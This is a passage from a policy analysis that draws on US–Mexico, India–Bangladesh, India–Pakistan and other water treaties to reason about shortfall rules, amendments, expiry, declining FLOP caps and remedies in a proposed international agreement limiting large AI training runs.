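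The other weakness is that nobody can take the chips back. Suppose the supplier delivers 100,000 chips every three months, and after a year the buyer expels the inspectors. Stopping the next delivery would be a weak punishment, because the buyer would still have 400,000 chips, enough to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about a week at the performance assumed earlier.

The electricity Canada receives suggests a safer arrangement. The United States sends it continuously and could stop if Canada no longer operated the dams as agreed. The equivalent for AI would be to rent out computing time on chips kept in a third country. A state that refused inspection would lose access the same day. But it would also have to run its work on machines that its rival might be watching or could persuade the host to switch off, so it would probably send only its less sensitive work there and keep the rest at home.

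## Shortfalls, amendments and expiry

Between October 2020 and October 2025, Mexico delivered about half of the Rio Grande water it owed the United States. The 1944 treaty survived because it requires Mexico to make up the missing water and gives it five more years to do so. A compute agreement would need its own rules for missed obligations, amendments and withdrawal.

### The Rio Grande account

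The United States is entitled to a third of the water that reaches the Rio Grande from six Mexican tributaries. Under the treaty, printed as *Utilization of Waters of the Colorado and Tijuana Rivers* (1946), that third must average at least 350,000 acre-feet a year (about 432 million cubic metres) over five years. The IBWC, the joint commission for the river, gives these final figures:

| Item | Acre-feet |
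|---|---|
| Owed for 2020–2025 | 1,750,000 |
| Delivered | 884,861 |
| Debt carried forward | 865,139 |
| Owed by 24 October 2030, including the debt | 2,615,139 |

Mexico met its quota for the first year of the new cycle by delivering about 431 million cubic metres, according to El Imparcial's *México entrega 431 millones de metros cúbicos de agua a Estados Unidos* (2026). But by 24 October 2026 the IBWC had credited only 3,159 acre-feet to the debt. At that pace, repayment would take about 274 years. To meet its quota and repay the debt on time, Mexico must deliver about 565,000 acre-feet in each of the four remaining years, over 60% more than the quota alone.

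A five-year average suits a river that depends on storms, but it delays any finding of a breach. In November 2024, just over four years into the cycle, Mexico had delivered 425,405 acre-feet, less than a quarter of the five-year total, according to the Environmental Law Institute's *Minute 331*. It was not yet in breach, because in theory it could still deliver the rest. If a compute agreement averaged over five years, a state could do all its training in the first few months and promise to stop afterwards. Three months, about the length of one large training run, would be a safer accounting period.

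### Earlier debts

Mexico has ended several earlier cycles in deficit. Robb Water Partners' *Rio Grande White Paper*, a background study for the American section of the commission, describes the oldest ones in detail.

| Cycle | Deficit (acre-feet) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1953–58 | 476,461 | Repaid in the next cycle |
| 1992–97 | 1,023,849 | Grew to 1,303,818 by September 2001 |
| 1997–2002 | Ended in deficit again | Mexico cleared the combined debt in 2005 |
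| 2010–15 | About 260,000 | Repaid by early 2016 |

Mexico eventually cleared all of these debts, but the one from 1992–97 took eight years instead of the five the treaty allows. The treaty charges no interest, so on paper Mexico loses nothing by delivering the water as late as possible.

Heavy rain can also cancel a debt. The two countries store their water in shared reservoirs, chiefly Amistad and Falcon. If the American share of the storage in both fills up, the treaty ends the cycle early and counts any debt as paid. This is reasonable, because the United States would have nowhere to put more water, but it also gives Mexico a reason to wait for a big storm instead of taking water from its own farmers.

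### Two rules for drought

The 1944 treaty has a different drought rule for each river. On the Colorado, if an extraordinary drought makes it difficult for the United States to deliver, Mexico's share falls in the same proportion as American use. If American use fell by 10%, Mexico would get 1.35 million acre-feet that year instead of 1.5 million, and the United States would not have to make up the difference. On the Rio Grande, Mexico may deliver late but still owes the full amount.

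The difference was deliberate, and Cordell Hull, the American Secretary of State, explained it in a message that President Roosevelt sent to the Senate with the treaty. Sanchez, Mumme and Eckstein (2025) note in *The extraordinary drought provision and the future of the Rio Grande* that the two countries also share the cuts on the upper Rio Grande, so the lower river is the exception.

Delaying delivery works well if a wet period follows the dry one. If the drought continues, the overdue water must be delivered when Mexico is least able to supply it. The commission tightened the requirement in 1969, when it agreed that Mexico must make up a deficit in addition to delivering the full amount for the new cycle. Proportional cuts are easier to sustain in a long drought, but the downstream state permanently bears part of the loss and has to trust the upstream state to report its own water use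 accurately.

Neither rule has a close counterpart in a limit on training. A drought can prevent a state from delivering water, but no natural event forces a state to train a larger model than it promised. Such an excuse makes sense for duties to provide something, such as a monthly chip count, which a flood or cyberattack could delay.

### Changing the rules by minute

A minute is a written decision of the joint commission. Both commissioners sign it and send it to their governments within three days. Some minutes need explicit approval from both governments. For the rest, a government's silence for thirty days counts as approval. The two countries can therefore change how they carry out the treaty without asking the US Senate to ratify a new one.

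Minutes have changed the practice on the Rio Grande considerably:

- **Minute 234 (1969)** set out how Mexico may repay a debt. One way is to transfer ownership of water already in the shared reservoirs, so that the account changes although no water moves.
- **Minute 293 (1995)** let Mexican towns borrow American water in a drought. Rain came, and they never needed to.
- **Minute 309 (2003)** used $80 million from a bank that the two countries own jointly to make Mexican irrigation more efficient, and required Mexico to send the saved water to the river.
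- **Minute 325 (2020)** ended a cycle without a deficit, three days before the deadline, through a transfer of Mexican water in the reservoirs. The United States promised to negotiate a loan of water if Mexican towns ran short as a result.
- **Minute 331 (2024)** gave Mexico new ways to deliver water earlier in the cycle. The Environmental Law Institute calls it the first substantial change to the delivery methods since 1969.

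Minutes do not always work. In Minute 307, of March 2001, Mexico agreed to provide 600,000 acre-feet by the end of July, but it did not keep that promise. The commission's engineers had forecast between 494,533 and 594,250 acre-feet, so even their optimistic figure was less than Mexico had promised. Mexican farmers and other water users also sued to stop the transfers, but the courts dismissed their cases.

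The two governments also argued over Minute 309, disagreeing about when Mexico should send the saved water, who should bear the losses on the way, and whether that water counted towards the treaty minimum or came on top of it. Robb Water Partners report that some people in the region have since opposed any further American funding for Mexican conservation projects.

A minute can also leave one side with a veto over later deliveries. Since 1972, minutes have let Mexico receive some of its Colorado water at Tijuana through American canals, but the United States must approve the request every year. In March 2025 it refused a request for these deliveries, which had averaged just 1,678 acre-feet a year since 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's *1944 U.S.-Mexico Water Treaty*. Mexico therefore lost little water, and the refusal was mainly a signal.

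### The agreements of 2025 and 2026

In April 2025, with six months of the cycle left, Mexico agreed to transfer water from the shared reservoirs immediately and to give the United States a larger share of the six tributaries until October. Mexico provided about 459,000 acre-feet between the adoption of Minute 331 and the end of the cycle, more than in the four years before. American officials credited Trump's pressure. The new minute and the weather may have helped too, and it is impossible to tell from the delivery figures how much each contributed.

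Facing the threat of a tariff, Mexico promised in the December 2025 agreement to release 202,000 acre-feet of water. USDA's *Mexico Agrees to Meet Water Treaty Obligations for Farmers* (2025) reproduces the joint statement, in which the governments said they intended to finish a repayment plan by 31 January. If one side did not comply, each country could "act sovereignly", subject to its treaty obligations. If Mexico released the full amount, nearly all of it must have gone towards the new year's quota, since so little counted towards the debt.

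The agreement of early 2026 may matter more. Rubio and Rollins (2026) announced in *Securing Critical Water Resources for South Texas Agriculture* that Mexico would deliver at least 350,000 acre-feet every year of the cycle, repay the whole debt under a detailed plan and attend monthly meetings. A yearly minimum lets the United States identify a shortfall after one year instead of five.

Mexico described the same agreement less firmly. Its foreign ministry said, according to Agri-Pulse, that the yearly minimum would depend on basin conditions and the treaty, and that drinking water and farming would come first. The two versions would conflict in a dry year. The first year did not test them, because Mexico delivered the quota.

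### The last days of the Ganges treaty

The Ganges treaty expires on 12 December 2026 unless India and Bangladesh both agree to renew it. On 6 December they had still not decided on a renewal, according to The New Indian Express's *Bangladesh 'eager' for India talks as Ganges treaty nears expiry* (2026). Bangladesh's junior foreign minister said on 3 December that formal talks had yet to begin.

The two governments also disagree about where to negotiate. India wants to use their Joint Rivers Commission, while Bangladesh says the commission can discuss a treaty but cannot conclude a binding one. The commission's last confirmed meeting of ministers was in 2022, after a gap of twelve years, according to The Straits Times' *Bangladesh presses India before Ganges water treaty expires* (2026).

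The treaty lets India and Bangladesh review the sharing arrangement every five years, or sooner if either asks. If they cannot agree on changes, Article XI appears to provide a safeguard by requiring India to release at least 90% of Bangladesh's share under the existing formula. With 60,000 cusecs at Farakka, an equal split gives Bangladesh 30,000, so the clause would guarantee 27,000.

That guarantee almost certainly ends with the treaty. Article XI of the official text, *Sharing of the Ganga/Ganges Waters at Farakka*, begins "For the period of this Treaty". Those words limit the whole sentence, and the drafters would have had little reason to include them if the 90% rule was to continue afterwards. Bangladesh could argue otherwise by pointing to the end of the same sentence, which applies the rule until the two sides agree on new flows.

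The clause is also weaker than it sounds while the treaty lasts. It guarantees Bangladesh a percentage of a share that shrinks with the river, so Bangladesh is not assured a fixed amount of water in a very dry year. Tamang's *Revisiting India* contrasts the clause with the 1977 agreement, which had a general guarantee of 80%.

The effects of expiry will not appear at once. *India-Bangladesh Ganga water treaty nears expiry* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that the last sharing season under the treaty is over, and the next would begin on 1 January. India might not reduce its releases then, but the formula will no longer bind it. The treaty will also no longer provide for the joint measuring teams, so the governments would have to agree to keep them.

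India and Bangladesh have gone without a sharing agreement before, from 1988, when the last of several short-term arrangements ran out, until 1996. Sheikh Rokon, of the Bangladeshi environmental group Riverine People, told The Straits Times that at least three rivers almost dried up in those years and that a large irrigation scheme stopped working for lack of water. He is a campaigner, and dry weather may have caused some of the damage, but his account is consistent with India's incentives at the time.

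### What each ending does to bargaining

Treaties that end in different ways leave negotiators with different results if their talks fail.

| Treaty | How it ends | If talks on new terms fail |
|---|---|---|
| Ganges, 1996 | After thirty years, unless both renew it | The sharing formula lapses |
| Indus, 1960 | Only through another treaty that both ratify | The old terms continue |
| Columbia, 1961 | After at least sixty years, if either gives ten years' notice | The old terms continue until the notice runs out |

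Expiry favours the state that can manage better without a treaty. The feeder canal at Farakka can carry about 40,000 cusecs. If 60,000 arrived in March and India filled the canal, Bangladesh would get 20,000 instead of the 30,000 due under the treaty's formula. After expiry, Bangladesh would therefore gain by accepting an offer of 25,000, even though that is less than its treaty share. Bangladesh's other options are slow. In May it approved its own $2.8 billion barrage, which will take years to build.

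India also has something to lose. The Lowy Institute notes that India and Bangladesh share 54 rivers and have important interests in trade and security. But India must also satisfy its own states of West Bengal and Bihar, and a deadline gives India little reason to hurry when missing it would suit those states.

The Indus treaty has the opposite effect. Pakistan keeps its rights if talks fail, so it has little reason to offer India new terms. India wanted changes but could not lawfully withdraw without Pakistan's agreement, and it eventually stopped carrying out most of the treaty. The Court of Arbitration has ruled that the treaty still binds India, which gives Pakistan a strong legal claim, but the monthly data exchange has not resumed.

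The 1944 treaty between the United States and Mexico also continues until both governments conclude another treaty to end it. It has been more stable, probably partly because the minutes let a government that dislikes a rule try to change the practice without challenging the treaty. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two countries have not fought over territory since the nineteenth century.

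Either country can leave the Columbia treaty by giving ten years' notice, which is long enough to build power stations or strengthen flood defences. Some duties, such as flood help on request, continue after termination. The two governments agreed on their 2024 outline although neither had given notice, so the possibility of an exit seems to have been enough to make them negotiate.

A compute agreement should have no fixed end date, because the leading state would gain most from letting it lapse. But governments are unlikely to accept a treaty they can never leave, so a notice period is the best compromise. Thirty days would be too short. The cluster of 100,000 chips in the earlier examples passes 10^26 FLOP in 29 days, so a state could give notice and finish a prohibited model before its rivals had reacted. A year would be better, provided limits and inspections continued throughout.

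If negotiators insist on an end date, they could add a clause that keeps the old terms in force for two more years while talks continue. India might not have signed such a clause in 1996, since it would have weakened the thirty-year limit. Two states that don't yet know which of them will be ahead when the agreement ends should find the clause easier to accept.

### A fixed cap loosens

A volume of water is as useful to a farmer in 2026 as it was in 1944. A given number of FLOP becomes more useful every year, because researchers find ways to train equally capable models with less computing. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of r each year, a fixed cap allows, after t years, the equivalent of

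r^t × the original cap.

If r = 3, as estimated earlier, then two years after the states signed, a cap of 10^26 FLOP would allow a model that would have needed 9 × 10^26 FLOP at signing. After five years, the factor would be 243 instead of 9.

The rate of algorithmic progress is uncertain. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, or fallen by a factor of 2.8 a year. Their plausible range for the halving time was five to fourteen months, which means a fixed compute cap would loosen by a factor of 3 to 28 over two years. Their data run from 2012 to 2023 and measure how well models predict text, so they miss most of the recent gains from reinforcement learning. The current rate for useful abilities could well be higher.

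One solution is to lower the cap on a schedule. Suppose that it falls threefold each year:

| Years after signing | Cap (FLOP) | H100-type chips needed to reach it in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 32,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 10,700 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,600 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1,200 |

If the true rate is within the estimated range, the cap would allow between 0.4 and 3 times as much after two years as it did at the start. A fixed cap would produce a much larger error.

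As the last column shows, lowering the cap leaves less room for unexplained chips. With a ledger of 5 million chips, inspectors could leave 32,000 unexplained and still rule out a secret run at the original cap. Three years later they could leave only about 1,200, or 0.024% of the total, and faster chips would reduce that number further. At some point inspectors would no longer be able to verify the cap, even if the cap itself was sensible, and the agreement would have to rely more on checking how the chips are used. A falling cap would also come to cover companies and universities that had nothing to do with the most dangerous models when the states signed.

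### Who may change the cap

A technical body could adjust the cap the way the Rio Grande commission adopts minutes. Its engineers would publish an estimate of the rate each year and propose a new cap, which would take effect unless a government objected within thirty days. The European Union already has a similar procedure. The European Commission can amend the 10^25 threshold in the EU's AI law to keep up with better algorithms and hardware, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments have a few months to object.

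The weakness is that any state with a veto can use it to keep a loose cap. On the Rio Grande, the commission aimed to adopt a new minute on reliable deliveries by December 2023 but did not do so until November 2024. During an eleven-month delay, a fixed cap would loosen by a factor of about 2.7. The cap should therefore keep falling on schedule by default if the engineers or the governments cannot agree. A state that wanted a higher cap would then have to persuade the others.

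The treaty could limit how far the body may change the cap, because governments might object to giving engineers power over national security. For example, the body could be allowed to lower the cap by no more than a factor of five in any year and never to raise it above the original figure. Governments would have to decide on any change outside those limits themselves.

### Debts that nobody can repay

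Even a water debt that is repaid can cause lasting harm. Texas's only sugar mill closed in 2024 for lack of irrigation water, Agri-Pulse reports, and repayment in 2030 won't reopen it. *Governor Abbott Demands Action On Mexico's Water Treaty Violation*, from the Office of the Texas Governor, quotes a Texas official as saying that the losses from late deliveries "cannot be recovered". The water Mexico transferred under Minute 325 came in October, after farmers' peak demand in July to September. Still, repayment clears the debt itself, and the farmers who receive the water get the same thing that was owed.

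A model trained in breach of an agreement still exists afterwards, and its owner can keep using it while serving any penalty. Three remedies could partly replace repayment.

Deletion is the most obvious remedy, but even if no hidden copy survived, the owner's engineers would remember how they trained the model, and other models might already have learned from its answers. Ordering deletion is still worthwhile because it would prevent the owner from openly selling or publishing the model.

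Reducing a state's future allowance is the closest equivalent to the Rio Grande debt. This requires an annual budget, because a cap on single training runs sets no total to subtract from. Suppose each state may use 3 × 10^26 FLOP a year for large training runs, and one state exceeds this by 10^26, or a third. If the budget falls to 10^26 FLOP the next year, deducting the same number of FLOP would take away the state's whole budget, while deducting the same share would take away only a third. The agreement has to specify which method applies. Deducting the same number of FLOP is harsher and therefore deters more.

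Neither version removes the advantage the state has already gained. If the prohibited model is good at AI research, it could help the state do more with its reduced budget. A government might then break the limit on purpose and accept the penalty, much as Mexico can deliver water late and in effect borrow it without interest. To deter this, the penalty would have to exceed the value of the lead, which nobody can estimate well in advance.

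A suspension of use would forbid the owner to run the model for a fixed period. Inspectors could compare the hashes of the models serving customers with that of the prohibited one, but even slight retraining would change the hash, so they would also need to test how the models behave. A suspension would cost a company most of its revenue from the model, and inspectors could lift it if the finding turned out to be wrong. It would be less effective against secret use by a government. The pod of 128 chips described earlier would be easy to hide and could produce about 3.5 billion tokens a day, which is plenty for an intelligence agency.

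Suspension is probably the best of these remedies for a company, and a reduced budget is probably the best for a state, but both are much weaker than stopping the run before it finishes. Carrying a debt forward would work better for small failures. A state that missed an inspection could admit two the following month, and a state that exceeded its budget by 1% because of a counting error could use that much less in the next quarter.

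## Which mechanisms kept working under hostility

Mexico repaid its old water debts to a country it was not fighting. War between the parties is a harder test of a treaty. When people say a river treaty "survived" a war, they may mean that it still binds both states in law, that its commission still meets, exchanges data and inspects dams, or that the states still release the water they promised.

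A treaty can stay in force even if its commission stops meeting or some of the water does not arrive. The Indus treaty is still in force, according to the Court of Arbitration's August 2026 ruling, although its commission has not met for years. The treaty and the commission both survived the 1965 war, but some of the water did not arrive.

### Canals without water in 1965

The Indus commission was active in the year before the war of September 1965. In October 1964 it toured rivers in Pakistan and saw seven works and the sites of five planned ones, India's irrigation minister told the Lok Sabha that year. It held its fifteenth meeting in Delhi in January 1965, then met in Pakistan in May and June.

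India was still delivering water from the eastern rivers to Pakistani canals because Pakistan had not finished its replacement works. Indian engineers controlled the gates. Ali (1965) wrote in *Letter dated 29 November 1965 from the Permanent Representative of Pakistan* that India cut off the Dipalpur Canal on 23 September, the day the ceasefire took effect and about three weeks before deliveries were due to end. Ali also complained that too little water had come down the Sutlej below Ferozepur since the middle of the month. A second group of canals, the Central Bari Doab Channels, should have started receiving water on 21 September but got none.

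In *Letter dated 20 January 1966 from the Acting Permanent Representative of India* (Singh, 1966), India denied any breach. It said that heavy shelling of the Ferozepur headworks had made it difficult, and at times impossible, to regulate the flow, and that Pakistan had not placed the order required each season for water in the Central Bari Doab Channels. Pakistan said the war had disrupted communications. India answered that Pakistan had sent a different notice through the World Bank in late September, and that both embassies were open. India's irrigation minister had already told the Lok Sabha in November that the missing order was fortunate, because two Indian districts had received the water in a very dry year.

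The two governments disagreed about who was to blame, but by both accounts Pakistan went short of water. NatStrat, an Indian research centre, maintains that India took no action against the treaty in any crisis before 2025. That may be true of India's formal policy, but it is not a reliable description of what happened at the canals.

The ordering rule made things worse because India owed no water if no order arrived. A broken telephone line could therefore leave Pakistan without water for a season. A rule that repeated last year's order by default would have removed India's excuse and temptation to withhold water.

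Cooperation recovered fairly quickly. After peace talks at Tashkent in January 1966, India offered to let water through once Pakistan ordered it, and to host the commission in Delhi. A minister told the Lok Sabha in 1967 that the commissioners had met in Islamabad that November and agreed on smaller deliveries for the winter, because the World Bank had certified that some of Pakistan's new canals were ready. Inspections had resumed by October 1968, the date of the Permanent Indus Commission's *Record of the Thirty fourth Tour of Inspection*.

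### Short wars and slow deadlines

The thirteen-day war of December 1971 is weaker evidence than it looks, because India had no scheduled deliveries left to withhold. It had stopped its deliveries from the eastern rivers on 31 March 1970, when the transition period ended. The Tribune reported at the time that India turned the last 4,700 cusecs into its own canals. On the western rivers, India was only required to let the water pass, and it had no large dam there to stop it.

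The commission's duties also came due too rarely for such a short war to interrupt them. The commission met yearly and the states had three months to supply data, so neither state had to do anything during those thirteen days to comply. The Lok Sabha's *Report of Permanent Indus Commission* (1971) records that the Indian parliament received the commission's annual report that July, and the next one was not due until June 1972. A war of the same length would be a much harder test for a compute agreement that required daily reports.

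Tours continued in the years that followed. The commission made its 71st in September 1982, so it had completed 37 since October 1968, or between two and three a year. Some were stages of a longer journey. The 1982 tour, for example, was the sixth part of the fifth general tour.

India and Pakistan fought the Kargil conflict in the mountains of Kashmir from May to July 1999. Neither government suspended any part of the treaty. The best evidence on data sharing is a later Pakistani statement, quoted in Newsweek Pakistan, that India sent advance flood information every year from 1989 until 2018. If that is correct, India kept sending it in the summer of 1999. Like the 1971 war, Kargil did not test deliveries.

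### New Delhi, May 2002

The strongest evidence for the commission is a meeting that both governments had good political reasons to cancel. Gunmen attacked the Indian parliament in December 2001, and India and Pakistan then massed about a million soldiers along their border. India withdrew its ambassador and cut road, rail and air links. On 18 May 2002 it told Pakistan's ambassador to leave. Ten days later, Pakistan's water commissioner was in New Delhi for the commission's 87th meeting.

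An Indian newspaper had reported that the ministry might postpone the talks. But the junior minister for water said the tension would "have no bearing on the talks", according to Dawn, and the two sides exchanged their data on the six rivers.

They settled very little else. The Lok Sabha's *Meeting of Indus Water Commission* (2002), a minister's written answer, lists what Pakistan wanted: two inspection tours, another meeting within three months about the Baglihar plant, and flood data for the coming monsoon, for which it offered to pay. India agreed only to consider these requests. The commissioners did finish their annual report and sign the minutes. Routine work therefore got done during a military standoff, but anything that needed a concession had to wait.

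### A long decline

In September 2016, militants killed 19 Indian soldiers at Uri, in Kashmir. Prime Minister Narendra Modi said that blood and water could not flow together, which NatStrat's *Revisiting the Indus Waters Treaty* calls one of the boldest remarks on the subject by any Indian leader. India called off the commission's meetings but resumed them in March 2017, as Diya TV reported, just before the treaty year ended. The suspension looked severe, but it may not have broken the duty to meet annually.

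The commissioners went much longer without meeting after a suicide bomber killed 40 Indian police at Pulwama in February 2019. They had met in August 2018 and did not meet again until March 2021. Aviation & Defence Universe (2021) gives the Covid pandemic as the official reason, which explains the lack of a meeting in 2020 but hardly in the ten months before. By Pakistan's account, the advance flood data had stopped too, because relations were fraying. At the 2021 meeting, Pakistan got no answers to its questions about Indian hydroelectric projects, according to Dialogue Earth's *Indus water talks resolve little, but raise hope for dialogue*.

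The commission numbers its meetings, which makes it possible to see how often it met.

| Period | Meetings | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| September 1960 to January 1965 | 15 | 3.5 |
| January 1965 to June 2002 | 72 | 1.9 |
| June 2002 to August 2018 | 28 | 1.7 |
| August 2018 to May 2022 | 3 | 0.8 |
| June 2022 to December 2026 | 0 | 0 |

Some of the early decline has an innocent explanation. After the transition period, the commissioners no longer had seasonal deliveries to arrange. The collapse after 2018 has no such explanation.

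Delay hindered tours more than open refusal did. At the August 2018 meeting, Pakistan was still asking for a special tour of the Jhelum projects, including Kishanganga, that had been pending since 2014. India's commissioner promised to arrange it promptly, according to minutes that Dawn obtained. Pakistani engineers did visit sites on the Chenab in January 2019. In May 2022 India promised that tours would follow the flood season, Arab News reported. The engineers' next visit was in June 2024, when they accompanied the neutral expert to Kishanganga and Ratle. India had asked for the expert and let the Pakistanis in with him at a time when it was no longer admitting them on their own. This is a good argument for giving an outside body its own right to visit.

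### What abeyance changed

When India put the Indus Waters Treaty in abeyance in April 2025, it stopped the regular data exchange and the tours of inspection. Melbourne Asia Review's *How water governance in the Indus Basin must be beyond fraught India-Pakistan* adds that India cancelled meetings of the commission. But the commissioners had last met in May 2022, and Think Global Health, a Council on Foreign Relations website, dates India's refusal to attend to 2023. The abeyance therefore made official a breakdown in meetings that had begun about two years earlier.

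Flood alerts still came, but only as the diplomatic messages that ISSRA criticises. The arbitration and the neutral expert's case went on without India. Even before the abeyance, the court had made some effort to hear India's side. In May 2024 it ordered Pakistan to produce papers from the commission and earlier cases so that the judges would have both governments' past views, according to an order published by the Permanent Court of Arbitration.

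India also took steps on the rivers that it had previously avoided. It restricted the flow through Baglihar and Kishanganga for short periods, according to Chatham House. *A Year After the Pahalgam Terror Attack* (Ranjan, 2026) reports that India also flushed sediment from the reservoirs at Baglihar, Salal and Dulhasti, and sped up work on four more plants on the Chenab. Without India's figures, Pakistan can see the river fall at its own gauges while a reservoir refills, but has to guess how long the drop will last.

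But most of the water kept flowing to Pakistan. The Hindustan Times' *17 months after abeyance* (2026) reported in September that India could use little more of the western rivers until it built reservoirs. A day later, Vatsa's *India-Pakistan Water Row* (2026) also concluded that India had more freedom in how it ran its hydropower plants but was years away from large-scale storage or diversion.

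Some arithmetic shows why. Ranjan puts the average flow of the three western rivers at 135 million acre-feet a year. Even the treaty would let India store up to 3.6 million acre-feet on them, and India has built only a small part of that. The full amount would hold

3.6 ÷ 135 × 365 ≈ 10 days

of average flow. Baglihar's pondage is far smaller. At a flow of 1,000 cubic metres per second, which the Chenab easily exceeds in summer, it would fill in

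32,560,000 ÷ 1,000 ≈ 32,560 seconds,

or about nine hours. In winter the river may carry only a seventh of that, and filling the same space could take more than two days. India can therefore hurt Pakistani farmers by changing when the water arrives, especially at sowing time, but it cannot yet keep much of it.

Neither government has shown any wish to restore the old arrangements. Business Standard's *The river in between* (2026) reported in October that India's terms were unchanged. Ranjan's *India-Pakistan Tensions Persist* (2026) reports at least four rounds of unofficial talks since the fighting of May 2025, but both governments disowned them. In June Pakistan complained to the UN Security Council about two Indian projects to divert water from the Chenab system, in a statement carried by Aaj News' *Pakistan raises Indus Waters Treaty dispute at UN Security Council* (2026). The two countries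 were still trading accusations at the Council on 18 November, according to an unsigned blog post, Global Rift's *India Froze the Indus Treaty. Now the Water Itself Is the Weapon* (2026).

### The picnic table

Israel and Jordan managed their shared water for decades without a treaty, although they were formally at war from 1948 to 1994. In the mid-1950s an American envoy, Eric Johnston, negotiated shares of the Jordan and its tributary the Yarmouk. Engineers on both sides accepted the plan, and the two governments largely kept to its figures even though the Arab League would not endorse it. Their water officials met secretly near the point where the rivers join, under the cover of the United Nations truce organisation, in what became known as the picnic table talks. Much of their work was practical, such as clearing the rocks and silt that affected how much water entered Jordan's main canal.

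The talks did not keep water out of the conflict. Israeli raids disabled that canal in 1969, after Palestinian attacks from Jordanian territory, and Jordan could repair it only after secret negotiations through the United States. But the officials kept meeting afterwards.

Secrecy probably helped. Cancelling the Indus commission's meeting in 2016 let India show its anger while giving up almost nothing, but a government can't make a public gesture by cancelling a meeting the public doesn't know about. The drawback for verification is that outsiders cannot learn from secret talks whether either side is keeping its word. We also know about these talks partly because they produced results. Other enemies may have tried the same thing and failed without any public record.

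The 1994 peace treaty turned the arrangement into a Joint Water Committee with three members from each country. It also lets Jordan, in effect, store winter water in Israel's Lake Tiberias and take it back in summer. During the 1999 drought Israel said it would cut its deliveries, but it supplied the water after Jordan protested. In 2021 Israel agreed to sell Jordan an extra 50 million cubic metres. The Gaza war stopped new cooperation, and in November 2023 Jordan refused to sign a planned exchange of solar power for desalinated water. Chatham House judged in April 2026 that the treaty's own water arrangements had "largely endured". The existing deliveries lasted better than the plans to extend them, much as the Indus commission's routine work had in 2002.

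### A committee with one real veto

The 1995 Oslo II agreement created the Israeli–Palestinian Joint Water Committee, which has an equal number of members from each side and decides by consensus. In January 2001, four months into the second Palestinian uprising, its two heads publicly asked their own people to keep pipes, pumps and wells out of the violence. The committee continued to work through several years of severe fighting, so it did very well if judged by whether it kept meeting.

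Jan Selby argued in *Dressing up Domination as "Cooperation"* (2003) that this standard is misleading. The committee has authority over water projects in the West Bank but none over what Israel pumps from the same aquifers on its own side of the line, so Palestinians need Israeli consent for a well but Israel doesn't need theirs. Projects in the large part of the West Bank under full Israeli control also need a permit from the Israeli military administration. In a 2013 study based on the committee's files and interviews with its members, Selby found that the Palestinian side had repeatedly approved water projects for Israeli settlements, which most governments consider illegal. He concluded that it had been under pressure to approve them to get its own projects through.

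Israeli officials and the hydrologist Haim Gvirtzman have replied that Palestinians received more water than Oslo II promised, left approved wells undrilled, and drilled many others without permission. Some of this may be true, but it doesn't answer Selby, because a state can supply more water than it owes and still decide alone which projects go ahead. The better reply is that the committee kept water running during the uprising and that Palestinians might have fared worse without it, though nobody can test that second claim directly.

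The committee kept meeting through an armed uprising but stopped in 2010 because the Palestinians would no longer approve settlement projects. It resumed in 2017, after a new agreement let each side lay pipes without the other's approval. Anyone assessing a joint body should therefore ask what it has refused the stronger side, as well as how often it met.

### Surveyors in a war zone

Cambodia, Laos, South Vietnam and Thailand set up the Mekong Committee in 1957 with the help of a United Nations commission. Cambodia broke off diplomatic relations with Thailand in 1961 and with South Vietnam in 1963, but all four countries continued to attend. Throughout the Indochina wars, the committee built a network of river gauges, mapped possible dam sites and developed flood forecasting. In Laos, the Nam Ngum dam began generating electricity in 1971, during a civil war, and sold some of it to Thailand.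 The sales continued after the communist victory of 1975, even when Lao and Thai soldiers were shooting at each other across the river.

The committee had two advantages that the Indus commission lacks. Foreign donors paid for most of its work, so a member that walked out would have lost money. The committee also collected facts and planned dams rather than dividing water, and most of the dams were never built, so its members had little to fight over.

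Funding was not enough to keep Cambodia participating after the Khmer Rouge took power in 1975 and cut off almost all outside contact. In 1978 the other three governments formed an Interim Committee, which continued measurements and smaller projects but could not plan for the whole lower river without Cambodia. Cambodia did not return until the 1990s. The other members kept taking gauge readings in its absence, which is an advantage of having each state run its own instruments to a common standard.

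### Counting disputes

Individual cases can mislead because people remember the striking ones. Wolf, Yoffe and Giordano (2003), in *International Waters: Identifying Basins at Risk*, tried to count every dealing between states over shared water from 1948 to 1999. They collected 1,831 and scored each from −7, a formal war over water, to +7, a voluntary union of the two countries. Of these, 1,228 were cooperative and 507 hostile. Only 37 involved violence, 30 of them between Israel and a neighbour, and no state declared war over water. They suggested that trouble comes when a basin changes faster than its institutions can handle, for example when an empire breaks up or an upstream state builds a large dam alone.

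Their figures are good evidence against predictions of frequent water wars, but they are less informative about commissions. The events come largely from news reports and treaty collections, so a commission that stops answering letters may not produce a recorded event. For example, the years of unanswered requests to inspect Kishanganga would barely appear in the data.

In *Weathering Climate Change*, Tir and Stinnett (2012) studied states that shared rivers between 1950 and 2000 and checked whether their treaties provided for monitoring, settling disputes, enforcement and an international organisation. Water scarcity raised the risk of military conflict, and treaties with more of these institutional features offset that risk.

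The difficulty is that states choose their own treaties. Take 100 friendly pairs of states, each with a 2% chance of a clash in some decade, and 100 hostile pairs, each with a 20% chance. Suppose that 80 of the friendly pairs have a commission but only 20 of the hostile ones do, and that commissions make no difference whatever. The share of pairs that clash would be

with a commission: (80 × 2% + 20 × 20%) ÷ 100 = 5.6%

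without one: (20 × 2% + 80 × 20%) ÷ 100 = 16.4%.

Commissions would seem to cut the risk by two-thirds. Researchers can adjust for past conflict, alliances and trade, but nobody has a full measure of hostility. The bias could also make commissions look less effective than they are, if states insist on stronger institutions when they expect trouble. India and Pakistan did so, and they have one of the world's most elaborate river treaties and have fought repeatedly. The statistics make it reasonable to think that institutions help somewhat, but they don't show which mechanisms would still be running in the second month of a crisis.

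### Why did the Indus treaty last so long?

Many writers credit the Indus treaty's design, but the design was the same in 2002 and 2025, so it cannot explain why the commission met in the first crisis and not in the second. *The Indus River Basin* (2007), a textbook case study, notes that the treaty is the only one that physically divides a river system between states. Each country could build on its own rivers without coordinating their daily operation with the other. According to *Future of the Indus Waters Treaty*, from the Pakistani institute SDPI, both countries spent the first fourteen years doing this. The treaty also has legal safeguards. In Dawn's *Law of the Indus* (2016), a Mumbai lawyer argued that breaking off diplomatic relations does not affect the treaty, and that if one side obstructs the commission, the other can go to arbitration.

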